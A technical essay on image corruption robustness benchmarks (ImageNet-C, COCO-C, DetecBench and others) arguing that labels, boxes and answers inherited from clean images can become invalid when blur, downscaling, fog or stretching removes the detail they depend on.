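# Image corruptions that destroy task-relevant detail in detection, segmentation and visual question answering

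## What image corruption benchmarks assume about their labels

An image corruption benchmark measures how well a computer vision model performs on degraded images. Its makers take a labeled test set, damage the images with blur, noise, compression, fog or a similar effect, and compare the model's scores on the damaged and original images. This comparison is useful in practice because cars, phones and hospital scanners often produce imperfect images.

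Most of these benchmarks reuse the labels people gave the clean images instead of having the corrupted ones relabelled. This saves a great deal of work and often does no harm, since a slightly blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. Reuse becomes a problem when the corruption removes the detail the answer depends on.

Suppose a photograph shows a city bus 240 pixels tall, with a route number 20 pixels tall above its windscreen. If the photograph is shrunk eightfold in each direction, the bus becomes 30 pixels tall and the number 2.5. It is still easy to tell that the image shows a bus, but no longer easy to tell which route it is. A benchmark that keeps the original answers will still mark a model wrong for not giving the route as "38".

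### The ImageNet-C recipe

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the standard procedure with a dataset named ImageNet-C. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 class names. The procedure applies a fixed list of corruptions to the test images at five severities, keeps the original labels, and reports how far the score falls.

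ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Models should not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how they handle new kinds of damage.

In their notation, *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its label, *D* the distribution that the labelled images come from, and *c* a corruption from the set *C*. Corruption robustness is then

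$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

This is the chance that the classifier gives the right label for a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. The corruption changes only *x*, so *y* stays the same. We call *y* the inherited ground truth, which means a label, box, mask or answer made for the clean image and reused for the corrupted one.

For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The headline score, mean corruption error (mCE), is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network with a 23.9% error rate on clean images, has an mCE of 76.7. A second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures only the increase in error due to corruption. ResNet-50 scores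 105.0 on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rate by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, they note that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. But the ratio counts errors on impossible images together with errors on hard ones. Suppose a model errs on 30% of foggy images and AlexNet on 60%, a ratio of 0.50. Now suppose the fog completely hides the object in a tenth of the images, and both networks fail on those. The error rates become 37% and 64%, and the ratio rises to 0.58. The better model now looks less robust, although it is no worse on any image where the object is visible.

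### The assumption, and why class names mostly bear it

A corruption benchmark measures robustness only if the original label is still the right output for the corrupted image. *MNIST-C* (2019), a corrupted set of handwritten digits, states this condition explicitly, requiring that a person still perceive the same label. It keeps 15 of 31 candidate corruptions, each at a severity that hurts model performance but preserves the content. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead takes the condition as a premise, classing common corruptions such as blur and noise as "safe" because they preserve the true label, however much they change the pixels. By contrast, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the same families of corruption to create ambiguous examples on which classifiers disagree.

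Assuming that a corrupted image keeps its label is usually reasonable when the label is one class name per photograph. ImageNet's objects tend to be large in the frame, and a class name has many cues behind it: outline, colour, parts and surroundings. If blur removes some of them, the rest are often enough. In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) found that people can identify the kind of scene from a colour thumbnail of 32 × 32 pixels. They could also report four to five of the objects in it with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognizable when shown alone. This is why "Is this a bus?" can still be answered after the eightfold downscaling.

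In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), 15 people classified clean images with 92.9% accuracy. They beat the neural networks on distorted images, but their accuracy also fell, and it fell faster under blur than under noise (the networks showed the opposite pattern). *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger comparison, with 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions, and found a wider gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had suggested. This gap is good evidence that much of the fall in classification scores is due to the models themselves. But it was measured only on class recognition, so it provides little evidence about finer tasks.

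Even class names may not remain valid labels at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the target object. ImageNet's classes also include more than a hundred dog breeds, and telling two terrier breeds apart takes more detail than telling a dog from a bus.

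### What the corruptions do to a 20-pixel number

Downscaling an image eightfold replaces each block of 64 pixels with one pixel of roughly their average colour, so a stroke 3 pixels wide shrinks to less than half a pixel. Pixelation in ImageNet-C then enlarges the small image to its original size, but this restores none of the detail. *Bandwidth limited object recognition in high resolution imagery* (2017) describes a case much like the bus, in which shrinking a 16-megapixel photograph to 640 × 480 completely removes the detail needed to transcribe a licence plate or recognize a face.

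Vision research suggests roughly how many pixels a character needs. Ohnishi and Oda (2020), in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*, start from the finding that people recognize letters mainly by patterns of 1 to 3 cycles per letter, where a cycle is one alternation of dark and light. A pattern needs two samples per cycle, so six samples in each direction should be enough. Earlier work they cite put the critical level of blur at about 2 cycles per letter, which would need only four. Their 17 participants, who had normal vision, needed less contrast to read letters as the height rose from 6 samples to 12, and gained little after that. In *Spatiotemporal Pixelization to Increase the Recognition Score of Characters for Retinal Prostheses* (2017), five people read every letter on a 10 × 10 grid and found letters sufficiently recognizable on an 8 × 8 grid.

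At 2.5 pixels, the route number is below all of these figures, and a person could not read it. A program given the typeface and the exact position of each digit might still tell a 1 from an 8 by the grey levels of the few remaining pixels, but it would be inferring the digit from that extra information.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which softens edges and merges strokes that lie close together. Its effect on a detail depends on how wide the average is compared with that detail. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a robustness test for models that answer questions about images, uses Gaussian blur with radii of 1, 2, 4 and 6 pixels. Its image library treats the radius as the standard deviation σ of the averaging weights. This blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with *f* cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²*f*²). On a digit 20 pixels tall, a pattern of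 2 cycles over the digit's height has *f* = 0.1, and the four settings leave 82%, 45%, 4% and 0.08% of its contrast. The last figure is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding erases it. A pattern of 2 cycles over the height of the whole bus keeps 95% of its contrast at the strongest setting.

Noise adds a random value to each pixel. It obscures thin or faint marks first, and large areas are fairly well preserved because the errors average out over many pixels. Wan and Wang's strongest noise has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, which falls to about 4 levels when averaged over a stroke of 50 pixels. A white number on a black panel would stay legible, but a grey number on a slightly darker grey might not.

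JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Low quality settings leave visible blocks, ripples beside sharp edges and smeared colour. The digits on the bus span only two or three blocks each, so their gaps and corners degrade early. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of failure with a photograph of a medicine box. Heavy compression removed the label's fine detail, and the model returned a different box from the same brand.

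Fog makes a scene paler and lowers its contrast. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a far-off pedestrian disappears long before a nearby bus does. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture without regard to distance. Edges stay in place but become fainter, and they are lost only once the difference in brightness is too small to register.

How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much detail it destroys. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, point out that fog alters the whole image but leaves local structure unchanged, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect on models. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the ImageNet-C corruptions on photographs with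 three common metrics. By peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared difference between pixels, the mildest fog (13.9 decibels) is further from the original than the heaviest Gaussian blur (20.8 decibels, where higher means closer). SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, ranks the two in the same order, but by LPIPS, a measure learned by a neural network, the blur is further from the original. Becker and colleagues note that none of the three directly measures relevance to a task.

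### Boxes, masks and answers

Other vision tasks ask for much more than a class name, and each has its own score.

An object detector must draw a box around every object of certain classes and give each box a class name and a confidence. Scoring uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the model detects. Average precision (AP) summarizes precision over all levels of recall. The older PASCAL benchmark uses an IoU threshold of 50%, and the widely used COCO benchmark averages AP over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

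Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score, mean IoU, measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class and averages it over the classes. In instance segmentation, each object gets its own mask, and the score is AP computed with masks instead of boxes.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question and returns an answer. The score is answer accuracy, the share of questions where the model's answer agrees with a reference answer. Many current VQA systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and reply in text.

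Give the bus photograph a pedestrian far down the street, 24 pixels tall, and wing mirrors on arms 4 pixels thick. Eightfold downscaling then treats the inherited ground truth quite differently from task to task:

| Task | Inherited ground truth | Detail it depends on | After downscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | "bus" | the bus, 240 pixels tall | 30 pixels; still right |
| Detection | boxes around the bus and the pedestrian | the pedestrian, 24 pixels tall | 3 pixels; the pedestrian's box is doubtful |
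| Segmentation | a class for every pixel | the mirror arms, 4 pixels thick | half a pixel; the outline is partly guesswork |
| VQA, "Is this a bus?" | "yes" | the bus | still right |
| VQA, "Which route is it?" | "38" | the number, 20 pixels tall | 2.5 pixels; nobody can read it |

Classifying a corrupted image requires only that one thing in it remain recognizable. Detecting every object requires that even the smallest remain visible, and segmenting the image requires that every boundary remain visible.

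Boxes and masks also record positions, so a corruption can make them wrong without hiding anything or changing the object's class. Elastic stretching moves parts of the image, and Becker and colleagues warn that the ground-truth boxes do not move with them. If a 20-pixel-wide object shifts sideways by 7 pixels, a perfect box around its new position has an IoU of 13/27, or 48%, with the old box and fails the 50% threshold. For an object 200 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 93%.

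### Keeping the answers to questions

Researchers applied the same method to detection within the year, and later to visual question answering. Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) built a test with 213,000 corrupted images in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*. *VisMoDAl* (2025) applies the ImageNet-C formula to vision-language models and also leaves *y* unchanged. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and changes the image but keeps the question, options and correct choice fixed.

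Changing only the image between two tests is sound design because any difference in the result must then come from the image. If the questions changed as well, they could also explain the difference. But the result could differ either because the model misread evidence that is still in the image or because the corruption removed the evidence.

Wan and Wang checked the altered questions in their benchmark more closely than the corrupted images. The benchmark takes 1,500 questions from three existing datasets and corrupts the image, the wording of the question, or both. Two annotators judged 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in every one. Wan and Wang calibrated the image corruptions using PSNR and SSIM over 21,300 comparisons, but did no similar audit of whether the answer could still be seen. They did look at the images when they reviewed 71 of the most fragile failures,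 and set aside four for problems with the input or its eligibility. They also left out scene-text datasets, so that the effects of misspelt questions would not be confused with those of reading text in the image. This removes many questions like the one about the route number, though general VQA datasets contain some too. By contrast, one of their examples asks how long ultimate frisbee has been an official sport, which can be answered however blurred the image is because the question names the sport.

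The severity number also does not establish whether a label still applies. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tuned six new corruptions to match the ImageNet-C scale by PSNR and SSIM before testing any model, and still found that corruptions of the same severity were not equally difficult. In SnapBench's retrieval task, a system must find the gallery item that matches a user's photo and short question. Annotators looked at 750 images at the highest of three severities and marked whether the target was still identifiable. It was identifiable in only 10% of images with downscaling, cropping, mosaic, watermarks or low light, but in 95% of those with compression, motion blur or rotation. All of the images kept their original labels.

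Even a mild setting can remove the detail a label depends on. Chen and colleagues describe a photograph of a smartphone at the lowest severity of resolution loss, for which the retrieval model returned the same phone in another colour. They judge the two indistinguishable at that resolution. A viewer could still answer a question about the phone model from the degraded photograph, but not one about its colour.

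So a corruption is label-preserving only for a given image and task. If the route number were 200 pixels tall, the eightfold downscaling would leave 25 pixels, and both questions about the bus would still be answerable. If it were 20 pixels tall, only one would be. Confirming that a benchmark's inherited labels still hold requires checking each image together with its question after the corruption, and a single "safe" setting for blur or fog cannot replace that check.

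A model may answer incorrectly because the corrupted image no longer determines the answer for any observer (information loss), or it may fail even though the image still does (model fragility). Accuracy measured against answers inherited from the clean images counts both as errors. Working out how much each contributes to a drop in score requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the answers people give when they see only the corrupted image.

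## COCO-C: corrupting a detection benchmark and keeping its boxes

In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues extended the ImageNet-C method to object detection. They corrupted three labelled datasets: PASCAL VOC, which has photographs of everyday objects in 20 classes; COCO, which has 80 classes; and Cityscapes, which has street scenes from cities in and around Germany. They named the corrupted versions Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to every test or validation image, so COCO's 5,000 validation photographs become 375,000. The original code accepted only fixed, square image sizes, so they rewrote it to take images of any shape. The corrupted images keep the boxes that annotators drew on the clean photographs.

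As with ImageNet-C, nobody is supposed to train on the 15 test corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before the final test.

### Two scores

The benchmark ranks detectors by mean performance under corruption (mPC), and adds relative performance under corruption (rPC):

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15\times 5}\,\sum_{c}\sum_{s}P_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

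Here *P*<sub>c,s</sub> is the detector's AP on images with corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *P*<sub>clean</sub> is its AP on the original images. mPC is the plain average of the 75 AP scores from 15 corruptions at five severities each, and rPC is mPC divided by *P*<sub>clean</sub>. Unlike ImageNet-C's mean corruption error, neither score is divided by a reference model's errors.

Even a perfect detector may be unable to reach an rPC of 100%. Suppose a corruption completely hides a fifth of the objects in every class, but their boxes stay in the ground truth. A detector that finds every visible object has a recall of 80%, so its AP drops from 100 to about 80 and its rPC is about 80%. It would look fragile by this measure even though it made no avoidable mistakes.

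### The 2019 results

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, on all three sets:

| Corrupted set | Measure | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | AP at 50% IoU | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO-C | AP over 50–95% IoU | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes-C | AP over 50–95% IoU | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

They call the Pascal images "rather simple" and connect the low Cityscapes figure with its many small objects. This is plausible, since small objects have less detail to lose. But they did not test it by scoring small and large objects separately, and the three experiments also differ in other ways.

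Pascal and COCO use different scoring rules. A predicted box with an IoU of 62% counts fully under Pascal's rule but passes only three of COCO's ten thresholds. If corruption makes boxes less precise without making the detector miss the objects, COCO's score drops and Pascal's may not. This could explain some of the gap between Pascal and COCO, but not the gap between COCO and Cityscapes, which use the same measure and start from almost the same clean score.

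Training also differed between the two datasets. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a later robustness benchmark, lists about 115,000 training photographs for COCO and 2,975 for Cityscapes, taken in ordinary weather. Faster R-CNN went through the Cityscapes images 64 times and the COCO images 12 times. A detector trained repeatedly on a few similar scenes may come to rely on cues that noise or blur easily disturbs.

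To improve robustness, Michaelis and colleagues repainted each training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, then trained Faster R-CNN on the originals and the repainted copies together. Its mPC on Cityscapes-C rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its clean score barely changed (36.4 to 36.3). Both tests used the same corrupted images and boxes, so the images must already have contained the information needed to gain those five points. Model fragility therefore accounts for at least about a fifth of the original 24-point drop. The other four fifths could be fragility or information loss. The gap in rPC between COCO and Cityscapes also narrowed, from 17 percentage points to 11.5, so object size probably doesn't fully explain that gap.

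In their COCO results, nine detectors with clean scores from 35.6 to 50.6 AP all lost between 17.6 and 20.5 points under corruption. The best of them, Hybrid Task Cascade, lost 17.9 points and Faster R-CNN lost 18.1. Their rPC values differ widely (64.7% and 50.2%) mainly because a similar loss is a smaller share of a higher score. Michaelis and colleagues noticed this pattern when they varied the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features. Each backbone lost a roughly fixed number of points under corruption, except under blur.

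A fixed loss could mean that the corruptions make the same objects undetectable to every detector, or that detectors trained on the same clean photographs share the same weaknesses. The repainting experiment supports the second explanation for at least part of the loss. When its training data included repainted copies, Faster R-CNN lost 14.2 points on COCO-C, though its clean score was 1.7 points lower.

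### Could people still see the objects?

Michaelis and colleagues open with a picture of a dragon from an HBO production. Faster R-CNN labels the dragon as a bird in the clean picture and misses it once they add snow. They remark that the objects are "still clearly visible to a human eye". This is a fair description of that picture, but the picture isn't from Pascal-C, COCO-C or Cityscapes-C, and the paper reports no test of whether people could find the objects in those datasets. It cites earlier work in which networks lost accuracy faster than people did, but that work was on classification.

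The researchers considered in one place whether changing an image might spoil its labels. Repainting can alter an object's contours, so they expected that training only on repainted images might hurt segmentation, but they found no sign that it did. The paper does not discuss whether corrupting the test images might spoil their labels.

They also tested whether larger changes to an image do more harm to a detector. For each corruption in Pascal-C, they compared Faster R-CNN's rPC with the root mean square error between corrupted and clean pixels. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.45) and opposite to the expected direction, as corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to hurt the detector less. This is largely because of fog and brightness, which spare local structure. Structural similarity (SSIM) did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction. The two correlations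 account for 20% and 23% of the variation in rPC. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.51 with only 15 corruptions. Both also come from one detector on the easiest of the three datasets.

For comparison, Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100K, a set of real driving videos. Its annotators drew boxes directly on the rainy, snowy or dark frames, so no boxes were carried over from clean images, and annotators could box only what they could make out. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather frames kept 99% of its clear-weather score in rain and 85% in snow. One trained on daytime frames kept 72% of its daytime score at night. These losses are much smaller than those on Cityscapes-C, but the conditions were also milder, with many of the "rainy" frames showing only a wet road.

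### DetecBench and the worst case

DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, covers 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to recent systems such as Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO. Its 4,087 evaluations include adversarial attacks, which are changes computed to fool a particular model, and 25 corruptions. Fifteen of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C, and the other ten are "3D" corruptions, which take the depth of the scene into account. The benchmark applies all 25 corruptions only at severity 3.

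The headline score is the detector's worst result:

$$\mathrm{GAM}_3=\min_{c}\,\mathrm{AP}_{c,\,s=3}$$

The generalization ability measure (GAM) is a detector's lowest AP across 23 corruptions. It excludes two kinds of video compression because they required too much computation for some detectors. A detector with an AP of 40 on 22 corruptions and 2 on the last has an average AP of about 38 but a GAM of 2.

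Every detector had a very low GAM. The detectors scored reasonably on most corruptions, though well below their clean scores, but failed almost completely on a few of the 3D corruptions, such as fog and two kinds of motion blur. The DetecBench team keeps these in the measure because it considers them very realistic, and takes the result as a sign of an "almost complete lack of generalization".

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Real fog can hide a car from people as well, so a realistic corruption may still make the inherited boxes wrong. Taking the minimum makes this problem worse, because a corruption that hides many objects is likely to set the score. When 61 detectors fail on the same corruption, they may share a weakness, or the objects may not be visible. Showing the foggy and blurred images to people would help tell which.

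DetecBench's comparisons between detectors are more reliable, since every detector is scored against the same doubtful boxes. They also hold when average scores are used instead of worst-case scores. Detectors with higher clean AP tended to do better under corruption. Transformer backbones did better than convolutional ones, except for ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design that roughly matched them. Model size mattered only moderately.

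DetecBench also reports AP separately for small, medium and large objects, and the three are strongly correlated across detectors. This is consistent with the small-object explanation for Cityscapes, because the correlation means only that detectors that do well on large objects also tend to do well on small ones. It would be just as high if fog removed 80% of every detector's score on small objects and 20% on large ones.

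### Equal severity, unequal distortion

Running everything at severity 3 makes sense only if severity 3 means roughly the same thing for each corruption. Becker and colleagues checked this in 2026 with COCO-Degradation, a set of 59 ways to degrade an image. Nineteen are the corruptions from Michaelis and colleagues, including the four meant for tuning. Another 24 come from research on image quality, which studies how people judge the way pictures look. The last 16 imitate faults in cameras and their electronics, such as a damaged sensor or a memory error. COCO-Degradation applies each of them at five severities to all 5,000 COCO validation photographs, producing about 1.5 million images. The main detector is YOLOv10-m, with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR as checks.

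Becker and colleagues left the severity settings as they were and measured how far each one moves the image from the original. Some of their PSNR figures for the ImageNet-C family, in decibels (lower means more distortion), are:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
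| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic stretching | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

At severity 3, frost causes about 50 times the squared pixel error of JPEG compression, a gap of 17 decibels. Even the heaviest JPEG compression changes the pixels less than the lightest Gaussian noise. A higher severity level does not always mean a stronger corruption. Frost is slightly milder at severity 4 than at 3, and elastic stretching is strongest at severities 1 and 2. A detector may therefore lose more points to misplaced boxes under elastic stretching at severity 2 than at 5.

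The same name can also refer to different corruptions or benchmarks. Gaussian blur from the image-quality family leaves the picture unchanged at severity 1 and doesn't reach the PSNR of ImageNet-C's severity-1 Gaussian blur (about 27.5 decibels) until severity 3. Becker and colleagues describe four versions of COCO-C, one of which uses simulated camera damage instead of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

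At the same nominal severity, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally reduce YOLOv10-m's accuracy more than the image-quality ones do. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of the two sets. The ImageNet-C corruptions are stress tests, while the levels of the image-quality corruptions mark visible differences in quality and may leave the objects intact. The older scores also depend on the settings chosen, so an rPC of 50% means that the detector keeps half of its AP under one particular mixture of settings.

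### Why measured distortion is not difficulty

Becker and colleagues warn against replacing the severity numbers with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS as a scale of difficulty. They call their measurements "descriptive rather than predictive" because none of the three metrics directly measures whether a change matters to the task. For example, a restoration method can improve a quality metric without improving detection, and can even make detection worse.

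An image can lose a labelled object and still have a high PSNR. If a 640 × 480 pixel photograph shows a distant pedestrian in a 20 × 20 patch, painting over only that patch, so that each of its pixels changes by 100 grey levels, removes the pedestrian and makes the box wrong. But the patch is only 0.13% of the image, so the PSNR is still about 37 decibels, higher than under any of the 15 test corruptions at severity 1. Severe brightening lowers PSNR to 9.4 decibels but may leave the same pedestrian clearly visible.

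A measure based on the detector's own responses might do better. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the same team trained a small network on a detector's internal features to flag degraded images. They then compared how easily the network flagged each of the 24 image-quality degradations, at each severity, with how much AP YOLOv10-m lost. The two rankings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.85), but the ordinary correlation was only 0.41. The network can therefore indicate which degradations harm detection more, but it is a poor guide to the size of the AP loss.

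The team does not claim that the monitor predicts failure on a given image, since objects in a degraded image may still be detectable. The monitor's measure of distance from a clean image rose steadily with severity for only 5 of the 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions. The team suggests that this is partly because higher severity levels do not always remove more of the information a detector needs. The monitor also gives one score for the whole image, so it cannot show which boxes still surround something visible.

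## Boxes around tiny and occluded objects

A box in a detection dataset records that an object is there, what class it belongs to and where its edges are. A corruption can spoil any one of these and leave the others intact. Thick fog may hide a pedestrian entirely, so the right output is no box. Noise may reduce a distant drone to a speck that could equally be a bird, so a box is still right but its class is a guess. Elastic stretching may shift a car several pixels away from its box but leave it easy to recognize.

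All of these problems get worse as objects get smaller. In COCO, an object is small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, medium if it covers up to 96 × 96, and large beyond that. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy et al., 2026) reports that about 42% of COCO's objects are small, so a problem confined to small objects can still affect many boxes.

### Scores by object size

Pathak and colleagues tested six open-vocabulary detectors, which take the names of the classes to look for as text. Their pixelation halves the photograph's width and height once per severity level, then enlarges the result. Before enlargement, an object originally 32 pixels wide is 4 pixels wide at severity 3 and 1 pixel wide at severity 5, while one originally 96 pixels wide is still 3 pixels wide at severity 5. The detectors kept more of their score on uncorrupted images for large objects than for small ones, and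 their scores began to drop at around severity 3.

This pattern could come from information loss, since few people could name an object from 4 × 4 pixels, or from model fragility. The result shows how much a benchmark's score depends on what its photographs contain. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13, a collection of 13 detection datasets, are small, and half of its images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. At severity 4, the detectors kept about 60% of their clean score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Pathak and colleagues warn that such a dataset can make detectors look more robust than they are.

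Comparing detectors on the same images gives a little more information about which boxes are still good. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, 2024), YOLO-World's AP fell from 39.3 to 0.6 at severity 5 of COCO-C's own pixelation, while OWL-ViT's fell from 26.4 to 8.5. YOLO-World did much better than OWL-ViT on clean images but much worse on pixelated ones, so a fair number of the objects it missed must still have been detectable. OWL-ViT's score at the lenient 50% IoU threshold fell to 29% of its clean value, and its average over all thresholds fell to 32%, which suggests that it lost objects altogether instead of just drawing less precise boxes.

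Drone photographs are a harder test because the people in them are small. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) corrupted two search-and-rescue datasets, HERIDAL and SARD, and tested three detectors. They point out that the clean boxes "stay exactly valid" because the corruptions change only the appearance of the image. The boxes do still mark where the people are, but the people may no longer be visible. At the strongest low-light setting, which leaves about a twentieth of the light, none of the detectors found any of the 337 people in HERIDAL or the 1,097 in SARD. That was the right answer if nobody could have seen these people in the darkened images.

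Vinaykumar and Kamasani raise this question themselves and offer some indirect evidence. At the mildest setting on HERIDAL, one detector, RT-DETR, found none of the people, but Faster R-CNN found 45%, so at least that many were detectable. They then retrained each detector on SARD images darkened to the two milder settings and tested it again at the strongest. YOLOv11, the third detector, now found 19% of the people, Faster R-CNN 12% and RT-DETR 6%. At least 19% of the boxes therefore still marked detectable people, and the zeros were partly due to the detectors. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 81% a better detector would find, and some may be impossible for any observer to find.

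### Visible but unclassifiable

Detection scores make it hard to tell whether a detector missed an object or found it and misnamed it. In *AVID*, Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026) studied only the naming problem, using birds and drones filmed from the ground. Of their 35,952 labelled targets, 99% are small by COCO's rule and 68% are 8 to 16 pixels across. They cut out a patch around each known target, without running a detector, then reduced the patch to eight numbers and estimated how far the birds' numbers overlapped with the drones'. Their measure is an upper bound on classification error under a simple statistical model, where 0.5 means the two classes are indistinguishable.

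The bound for colour images was 0.148 on clean patches. The strongest speckle noise raised it to 0.375, so much of the difference between birds and drones was lost even though the location was given. The strongest Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 5.5 pixels, raised it only to 0.186. The small rise is surprising because, on a target 14 pixels across, this blur leaves less than a hundred-thousandth of the contrast in a pattern of 2 cycles, so almost none of the outline can have survived. The remaining separation probably comes from something coarser, such as overall brightness or the sky behind the target. If so, a classifier could correctly label a target so blurred that no person would be willing to name it.

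### How far a box can move

When a corruption moves an object, the damage to its box is a matter of arithmetic. If a square box of side *n* shifts by *d* pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is a square of side *n* − *d*, and

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{(n-d)^2}{2n^2-(n-d)^2}$$

For a 10-pixel box and a shift of one pixel, this is 81/119, or 0.68. For a 100-pixel box it is 9,801/10,199, or 0.96. The table also gives the number of COCO's ten IoU thresholds that a perfect box around the object's new position would pass:

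| Side of box | Shift of 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.68 (4 of 10) | 0.47 (0) | 0.14 (0) |
| 32 pixels | 0.88 (8) | 0.78 (6) | 0.55 (2) |
| 100 pixels | 0.96 (10) | 0.92 (9) | 0.82 (7) |

IoU depends only on *d*/*n*, the shift as a share of the box's side. With an equal shift on both axes, a box fails the 0.50 threshold once the shift exceeds 18% of its side, and the 0.75 threshold once it exceeds 7%. Raghavan and colleagues, who were measuring the misalignment between a colour camera and an infrared one, recommend reporting displacement as a share of the target's size, because 5 pixels is half of a 10-pixel target but a tenth of a 50-pixel one. The same reasoning applies to boxes. Their corrupted set includes simulated camera shake, with a maximum shift of 1 pixel at severity 1 and 3 pixels at severity 2. On a 14-pixel target, a 3-pixel shift on both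 axes gives an IoU of 0.45. Unless the annotated boxes move with the image, a detector that localizes such a target perfectly could fail from severity 2 onwards.

Elastic stretching is the clearest case among the ImageNet-C corruptions, and aerial photographs provide some evidence of its effect. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied 19 corruptions to aerial images of planes, ships, vehicles and other objects. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone of one detector, RoI Transformer, with the newer ConvNeXt-T raised its score under 18 of the 19 corruptions (from 49.2 to 63.5 under fog, for example), but lowered it from 35.0 to 32.0 under elastic stretching. Their best detector, ReDet, also beat RoI Transformer under every corruption except elastic stretching.

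Misplaced boxes would explain this well. A better detector finds more of the stretched objects, but those detections don't count if the annotated boxes are still in the old positions. Other explanations are possible, and Swin backbones did gain about 2 points under elastic stretching (compared with 9 to 15 in fog). The box explanation would be easy to check, because the program that stretches the image computes where each pixel goes and could move the boxes too.

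Glass blur also moves pixels, but it does less harm to a box's position. It swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. In the yamle software library's copy of the ImageNet-C code, the strongest setting for 64-pixel images allows swaps of up to 2 pixels and repeats the process for two rounds. Because the swaps go in all directions, they make an outline ragged without shifting its centre. This hardly matters for a 100-pixel object, but a 10-pixel object's outline may disappear because the swaps can reach most of its interior.

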